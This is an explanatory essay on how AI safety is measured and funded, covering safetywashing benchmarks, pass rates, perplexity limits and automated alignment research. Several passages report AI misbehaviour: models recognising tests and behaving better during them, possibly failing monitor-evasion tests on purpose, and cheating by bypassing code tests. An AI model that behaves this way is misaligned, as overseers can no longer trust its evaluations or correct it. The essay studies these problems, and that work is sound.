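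The same method works on a small invented table with two capability benchmarks and three safety benchmarks. Higher scores are safer in the last three columns.

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Ethics quiz | Jailbreak resistance | Ignorance of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −1.67 | 55 | 70 | 90 |
| B | 30 | 40 | −1.39 | 60 | 90 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 0 | 72 | 50 | 70 |
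| D | 50 | 75 | 1.17 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| E | 60 | 80 | 1.89 | 85 | 60 | 50 |

With only two benchmarks that rise together, the first principal component gives them equal weight. Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above average in maths and 1.26 above average in knowledge, so its capabilities score is (1.41 + 1.26) ÷ √2, or 1.89. For n models, the agreement between two rankings is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

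The ethics quiz ranks the models in the same order as the capabilities score, except that C and D swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Anyone who builds a more capable model can therefore expect a better quiz result without doing any work on ethics. Jailbreak resistance has a correlation of −0.3, so capability predicts it poorly. Ignorance of weapons has a correlation of −1, because each more capable model gets a worse result.

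Real benchmarks vary almost as widely:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as scholarships | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
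| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested largely measure general capability. For comparison, they note that pairs of capability benchmarks have an average correlation of about 0.68. A stricter comparison is the correlation between a typical capability benchmark and the capabilities score. This is about 0.84 (the square root of 0.71), because the score accounts for 71% of the variation. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come close to that figure, so they ranked these models much as another capability benchmark would.

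Calibration is a good example of how a capability measure can pass for a safety measure. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. Researchers often use the Brier score, on which lower is better. For a model that gets a share a of its answers right and always claims the same confidence c, the score comes to

Brier score = (a − c)² + a × (1 − a)

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model gets 60% of its answers right and assigns each answer 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A second model gets 90% right but assigns every answer 100% confidence. It scores 0.10, and because lower is better, it looks much better calibrated than the first. Among real chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on the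 first term alone.

Warnings from a benchmark's creators don't always prevent misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose text makes the answer clear. Its creators meant these as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, where a biased model would rely on stereotypes. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as evidence of safety, although those results correlated with capability at 0.77.

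A funder should be most suspicious of such a benchmark when an applicant compares different models. The score would probably have improved without the applicant's work, and in the earlier Bayesian example that possibility made an improvement nearly worthless as evidence. The jailbreak team has stronger evidence because it tests the same model before and after its work. Ren and colleagues accept that a comparison on one model can isolate a real safety gain, but they doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite research on corrupted images, where later work moved away from measures that had controlled for capability.

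"Safetywashing" is less convincing on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It classes GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and QuALITY as capability benchmarks, and concludes that much oversight research is capability research under another name. A model's raw score on GPQA does measure capability, but someone studying debate can use the same questions to measure how much more often a human judge reaches the right answer after hearing two models argue. The raw score's 0.78 correlation with general capability gives no information about that improvement.

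### What a low correlation leaves open

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that scored models at random would also be unrelated to capability. With 26 models, its correlation would fall between about −0.39 and 0.39 in 95% of cases, and the researchers treat anything below 0.40 as low. The method can therefore expose some bad safety benchmarks, but it can't distinguish a good one from one that scores models at random.

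The models are also old. The most capable ones in the study's published sample, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, are from 2024 and predate models that reason at length before answering. Correlations with capability can change between generations. The study suggests that ANLI, one of its text benchmarks, measured something distinct from capability in early language models, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 0.82. The correlation for jailbreak resistance could have risen or fallen since then, because developers have worked hard on resistance while attackers have gained better tools.

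Ren and colleagues want the creators of every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, and they want researchers to design benchmarks that more capable models don't pass automatically. They don't call for less measurement. They also advise safety researchers to leave problems that larger models will probably solve and work on those that will remain or get worse, such as sycophancy. Their position differs from both sides of the main dispute. They share Wentworth's suspicion that much of the field works on the wrong problems, but they put part of the blame on the kind of theory he admires, and call alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine-learning research.

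They base that judgement on how badly verbal arguments predicted the correlations. People had given much the same reasons for thinking that older adversarial tests and modern jailbreak tests both measured something separate from capability, but they were right only about the jailbreak tests. This is a good reason to check such claims with data. It doesn't show that theory is a poor guide to which dangers matter, because the study covered only areas with established benchmarks, and agent theory had none. The researchers accept that speculation can help people notice possible failures, and give corrigibility as an example.

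### Known risks and pass rates

A benchmark can be independent of capability and still miss most of what makes a system dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, first posted January 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and compares them with how engineers assess risk in other fields.

The review found that 170 of the benchmarks, or 81%, test only for risks their creators had already identified, using fixed triggers such as a list of known jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new ways to cause a known type of failure. Five deal with problems that machine-learning specialists have documented but safety researchers rarely test, such as how a model performs on data unlike its training data. Only two had designs that revealed risks nobody had anticipated, including herd behaviour among groups of AI agents.

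A test for a known risk can still be very useful, but people may read a good result as a verdict on the whole system. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend mapping what a benchmark can and can't measure, and they want its creators to list the risks it leaves out. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with such a list. Although people can list only the gaps they have noticed, writing a list takes little effort and would give decision-makers the warning Dai wants them to have, that important problems may exist where they see none.

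The review's other main criticism is that 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety to a pass rate, which ignores how often a situation arises and how much harm a failure causes. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harm, and only 14 of those have a principled basis for the boundaries. As a partial remedy, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. The table applies their formula to their data on an older model, Claude 3 Haiku.

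| Type of request | Refused in tests | Share of real requests | Not refused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The paper prints different results for the last two rows, but they don't follow from its formula. On the corrected figures, the model is about seven times as likely to comply with a sexual request as with one about self-harm. Because people make sexual requests far more frequently, it complies with them about 800 times as often. A developer who looked only at refusal rates would miss most of that difference. Frequency alone doesn't determine what the developer should fix first, since one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than hundreds of sexual stories.

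The review's own trial benchmark, on American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health, also includes severity. Two of the models it tested, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5, each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury. Yu and colleagues nevertheless estimate that gpt-5.6-sol has about 14 times the potential for harm, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health official needs to know that, but the equal failure rates are more relevant to a parent choosing between the two chatbots. The estimate also depends on guesses about how often teenagers ask for this kind of help, and the researchers warn that it doesn't count actual injuries.

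These repairs work best for common harms. Researchers can sample real conversations to see how often people ask about self-harm, but nobody can look up how often an AI system tries to escape human control, or how bad the result would be on average. Where such data is missing, Yu and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin, as engineers do. A bridge designer who calculates a load of 10 tonnes may build for 30. A company could likewise treat a measured failure rate as the minimum to expect in real use, though choosing the size of the margin would still take judgement.

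The review's counts have limits too. The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and describe the figures as trends. They also counted every benchmark once, so a test that nobody uses counts as much as one that every major developer reports. The evidence behind developers' decisions could therefore be stronger or weaker than the review suggests, depending on whether they rely mostly on the better benchmarks or the easy ones.

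### Models that recognise tests

A safety score can also mislead because the model behaves differently when it is being tested. In one set of tests Anthropic ran in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

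The comparison shows that a perfect score depended partly on the model recognizing the test. Neither figure is the true rate, however. The first comes from a model that often recognized it was being tested. The second comes from a model that researchers had modified, which removed only some of that awareness and may have changed other things about its behaviour.

The problem seems to be growing. Apollo Research (2026), a lab that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, describes test awareness as rising among the most advanced AI agents. Suppose a company ran 500 tests for misaligned behaviour and saw none. If the model never suspected a test, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.6%. If the model suspected a test in 480 of them, only the other 20 would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the company could be 95% confident only that the rate in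 those conditions was below about 14%.

That calculation assumes the worst about the other 480 tests. A model that considers that it might be in a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. It may also have the same suspicion when working for real customers, in which case its good behaviour could carry over. To find out, researchers would need tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, and those are getting harder to build.

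The measured rate of suspicion depends on how researchers count it. A tester can rewind a conversation after the model mentions a test, then try a different message. Suppose the model voices suspicion in only the first of three versions. The conversation scores 100% for awareness if any version is enough, 33% if researchers take the average, and 0% if they look only at the last version.

A falling rate wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, either, because a developer could train a model to stop mentioning tests without making it any less likely to recognise them. Apollo Research warns that test awareness "undermines the evidentiary basis for evaluations" and expects more capable models to be better at hiding it.

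Both critics and defenders of measurement can cite Claude Sonnet 4.5. Critics can point out that the most reassuring score was also the least informative, and that anyone rewarded for reaching 0% would have had every reason to stop there. Defenders can reply that researchers found the problem by measuring something else. Without the second experiment, nobody would have had the 8% figure, and someone relying on general impressions would probably have been fooled too, because the model was behaving impeccably. The defenders are right about how the problem was found, but the second experiment happened because somebody distrusted an excellent result. A funder who pays for excellent results gives researchers little reason to question them.

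One response is to rely less on tests before release and more on monitoring AI agents while they work. Companies often have one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning. This requires no artificial test, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 post by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening too. The post also mentions an incident during the institute's own testing in which a system didn't behave as intended.

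### A limit tied to perplexity

If safety is this hard to score, companies could instead measure capability and agree not to let it get too far ahead of their safeguards. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for doing this with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. "Loss" is the exponent in this formula, so the two measures always rank models in the same order.

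Pachocki argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a vast amount of data. OpenAI published figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, using a fixed sample of its own code that the models hadn't trained on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Models eventually solve most benchmarks, but perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

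A limit based on perplexity would hardly have reflected how much OpenAI's models changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the two models had similar perplexity, although they were almost three years apart. During that time, OpenAI's models learned to reason through difficult problems, mostly thanks to reinforcement learning.

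In December, Kaplan made this his first objection. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, he compared several OpenAI models on a score that combines many capabilities. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

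His second objection is that companies could easily make the number worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z would assign zero probability to any text containing it, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but the score might also worsen if the company changed how the model divides text into pieces or what it trains to predict, and the company could have an honest reason for either change.

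Overconfidence is a subtler way to do this. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. For example, two models might answer the same ten two-choice questions. One gets eight right and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 80%, so its perplexity is 1.65. The other gets nine right but always gives its chosen answer 99.9%, and its one mistake raises its perplexity to 2.0. If models with perplexity below 1.7 were blocked, the more accurate model would be allowed through.

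Kaplan also worries that if a limit covered only the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. With a company in Dana's position, this is another case of the multitask problem, in which a rule that covers one activity pushes effort into another that may be more dangerous.

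The proposal still has some value. Pachocki had acknowledged that it doesn't account for advances outside pretraining, and he wanted to use other measurements as well. Larsen and colleagues think even a limit on perplexity alone would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party enforced it, because it would slow progress and could be improved later. They are more concerned about what happens when a limit ends. Companies would keep discovering better training methods while it applied, and a company that broke the agreement or stole the methods could use them all at once. Kaplan makes a similar point about companies having time to find better methods.

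Some faults in the measure may also matter less than critics feared. OpenAI had tested its models on code, which recent models train on more heavily, so critics worried that the improvement could be partly an illusion. Ivanov tested 19 open-weight models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and the choice of text made little difference to his results. Publishing the figures also had a more immediate benefit, because it led to two rivals disclosing information that AI companies usually keep secret. After OpenAI released its figures, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic on 30 November to do the same, and Kaplan released Anthropic's four days later.

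Nobody claims that perplexity measures safety. Under Pachocki's plan, safety would come from crossing each limit only once people are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Someone would have to measure how good they are, too. Kaplan would track how well models can evade monitoring, along with their overall capability after training and how much they speed up AI research. But a model that can evade a monitor may also be able to recognise a test of that ability and fail it on purpose.

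## How AI research tools change the balance

AI systems are becoming good at raising safety scores, whether or not those scores track safety. Developers can most easily improve an AI at tasks whose results are quick and easy to check, and funders can often judge those tasks easily too. AI tools may therefore speed up measurable work long before they help much with agent theory or advice to a regulator. It is less clear whether this will free people for hard-to-score work or draw even more money away from it.

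### Three ways to check research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people check the results. In "number go up" work, they look at whether a metric improved. Capability research has many of these metrics, and safety research has some, such as how often a model flatters its users. In normal science, people ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, but they can settle many disputes with another experiment or a proof. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future, they mostly have to think and argue. The division doesn't depend on how hard an idea was to find, so relativity, though a great conceptual advance, doesn't count as conceptual research here because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

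With a metric, a developer can let an AI make thousands of attempts and reward the best ones. The AI may cheat, for example by bypassing the tests that check its code, but people then have a specific test to fix. If a philosopher rates an AI's arguments, training may teach the AI to appeal to the philosopher's biases, and sometimes the philosopher won't know what to think of an argument. When people can't fully check a colleague's argument, they also rely partly on knowing that the colleague is trying to get it right. They have less evidence of that for an AI, so its arguments are harder to trust.

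Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science. In one of his examples, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. Other people can repeat the experiment, and different explanations of the result make different predictions. Researchers can look inside a model and rerun it at will, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, and the experiments often need less computing power than capability research. People have a fairly good record of judging normal science, and companies have commercial reasons to automate it in fields like biology. Carlsmith is therefore reasonably optimistic about automating this part of alignment, although a mistake there could do far more harm than a failed training run.

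He still expects safe superintelligence to require conceptual research, and hopes that AI systems can first run many experiments on how to check such research. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether those people catch them with AI help. One reader saw a problem with relying on AI for conceptual work, because a person can usually check an AI's claim that something is missing from an analysis, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Planted mistakes would have to resemble real ones to test whether an AI is right when it says nothing is missing.

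### Which research will speed up first?

In January 2026, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecast the order in which ten research areas would reach ten times their current rate of progress. It rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for areas that AI could speed up more easily. The quality of feedback and how much a shortage of labour, rather than computing power, holds the area back had the highest weights, at 2.5 each. The other factors were reliance on routine engineering rather than new insight (1.5), short tasks (1.0), companies' incentive to automate the area (0.5), a low risk of sabotage by misaligned AI (0.4) and available data (0.2).

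| Area | Type | Feedback quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that lets models act as agents | Capabilities | 7.5 | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 9.1 | 7.09 |
| Producing and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.0 | 6.22 |
| Later stages of training | Capabilities | 7.4 | 6.21 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Safety | 3.6 | 5.93 |
| Control of possibly misaligned AI | Safety | 4.4 | 5.78 |
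| Interpretability | Safety | 3.9 | 5.53 |
| Algorithms for pretraining | Capabilities | 7.5 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 3.9 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 4.04 |

Capabilities areas average 6.45 and safety areas 5.21. Almost all of this gap comes from feedback quality, without which the averages would be about 6.0 and 5.9. Alignment theory comes last even though it scores 10 out of 10 for needing labour and hardly any computing power.

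The forecast relies heavily on judgement. The author spent about a week on it, skimmed papers from each area, and combined personal ratings with those of three AI models in a ratio of five to three. The author also chose the weights and warned that the conclusions are sensitive to them. One reader expected capability research to become harder as AI improves, because developers may need week-long tests to see whether a change helped an AI that can do week-long tasks, while many safety experiments would stay short.

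Among safety areas, evaluations have the highest overall score but a lower feedback rating than all the others except theory. Running an evaluation produces a number, but nobody has an equally simple way to tell whether the evaluation is any good. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI tools may therefore raise scores on existing benchmarks much sooner than they help people build better ones.

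### The state of play in late 2026

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

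IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. Claude might overrate its own contribution, though a constant bias wouldn't explain such a steep rise. The single figure also can't show whether safety or capability research gained more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that existing data more broadly may not answer that question.

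In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. Their evidence includes an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in credits for each, plus computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

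The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credits unspent. When AI reviewers criticized a weak design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues cite other experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks with a fixed metric. One of those tasks, using a weaker model to train a stronger one, is alignment research.

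Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A second agent, built on a different company's model, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions, but developers have since released stronger models. The experiment also covers only one point in time, so it is better evidence that a "chasm" exists than that it is "growing". Some evidence suggests that research judgement is improving. Anthropic tested Claude on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score against human researchers rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

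### Two conclusions about funding

If AI makes measurable work cheap, it seems natural for people to move to the work AI does badly. The January forecast advises researchers to consider focusing on concepts, insights and possible threats, and leaving much of the engineering to AI. But cheaper measurable work also gives a funder more results for each dollar, which could make the advisers to a regulator look even worse compared with the jailbreak team.

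Suppose a funder has $10 million, and a unit of either kind of work costs $1 million. AI tools then cut the cost of a unit of measurable work to $100,000. The best way to spend the money depends on how the two kinds of work combine:

| How the work combines | Best split before | Best split after |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit of one needs a unit of the other | $5 million each | $0.9 million measurable, $9.1 million hard to score |
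| Value is the square root of their product | $5 million each | $5 million each |
| Their values simply add up | Any split | All $10 million measurable |

The first row shows the case for moving people. If every dangerous-capability test needs an official who can act on the result, cheap tests make officials the bottleneck. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar argument about society as a whole. They expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. But if a jailbreak filter does good by itself, as in the last row, even an unbiased funder should buy more filters until additional ones are no longer as useful.

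Moving people also depends on funders asking what the next dollar would add to the field. If they instead compare what applicants can show, the pull toward measurable work could grow stronger. A jailbreak team that used to report one tested defence per grant might now report ten, while the advisers still have nothing to put on a graph. In the multitask model, too, a fixed reward per benchmark point becomes a stronger incentive when an hour's work earns more points.

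Both conclusions could be right, because one is advice to researchers and the other is a prediction about funding. Researchers might see that they are needed in agent theory and still be unable to get a grant for it. Switching fields is also difficult, because an engineer who is good at blocking jailbreaks may have little talent for philosophy or for dealing with officials.

Funders may stop being impressed by results that anyone can produce in a weekend. This would be reasonable, because a better score is weaker evidence that a problem is tractable when teams can easily try many methods. Suppose a method that doesn't work has a 2% chance of improving a score by luck. A team that tries five such methods has about a 10% chance of at least one false success, but a team whose agents try 100 has an 87% chance. A test that the agents haven't seen would expose most of these false successes. Funders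 might instead expect ten results where they used to expect one, which would leave researchers as busy with measurable work as before.

The January forecast also recommends turning more safety problems into number-go-up science, so that AI can help with them before capability research gets too far ahead. AI tools could then help with some neglected problems, but funders would also have more metrics to favor. The advice is good only where the new metric captures the problem, which reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders did not. Companies and funders could find out which way the balance is moving by tracking how researchers divide their time, a metric that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes.

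### Forecasting as a test case

Forecasting is epistemic work that already has a good score. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments in which AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters give probabilities for the same events. Metaculus scores forecasts logarithmically, and on a yes-or-no question the professionals' lead comes to

lead = 100 × ln(professionals' probability for what happened ÷ bots' probability for it)

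If the professionals gave an 80% probability to an event that happened, a 20-point lead means the bots gave it about 65%, and a 0.26-point lead means they gave it 79.8%.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 20.03 points per question in spring 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last two leads are too small to distinguish from luck. But the four best individual forecasters in the summer were all human. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so anyone relying on bots needs to know which ones are good.

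The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a second benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts, and that the questions in Metaculus's competitions are all short-term. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but a competition that finishes within months can't show how well anyone predicts the next decade.

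The score made this progress visible but may not have caused much of it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind bots built for forecasting, so much of the improvement probably came from models becoming more capable overall. Whatever the cause, forecasts that once took a team of experts weeks and cost thousands of dollars are becoming cheap, and people who advise governments or make grants can use them.

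The questions funders most need to answer are harder to score. A funder would like to know how much three years of advice to a regulator would reduce the chance of a serious AI accident. That requires a conditional forecast of what will happen if the funder pays for the advice, and a comparison with what would happen otherwise. About a year before Alexander wrote, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead about causes. If regulators seek advice mainly when they expect trouble, accidents may be more common where advisers work, even though the advisers are helping.

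Forecasters also have a poor record on AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI has since solved one. A funder who used such forecasts to choose safety projects could have badly misjudged how much time was left.

Some epistemic work, such as deciding which values an AI should serve, can't be checked against later events. And a forecaster who answers every question well may never think to ask about a danger that everyone has overlooked. Researchers can still compare an AI's judgement with experts'. According to Newsroom America, METR had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. Carlsmith thinks analytic philosophers agree fairly well about what counts as good work, even when they disagree about the answers. But a model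 trained to match their ratings would also learn their shared mistakes.

Causal forecasts may be easier to test. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilization, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. If AI forecasts the effects of such changes well, a funder would have some reason to trust its estimate of what the regulator's advisers will achieve. This evidence would be weak because a game is easier to predict than a government, and nobody can check the estimate by replaying the three years without the advisers.
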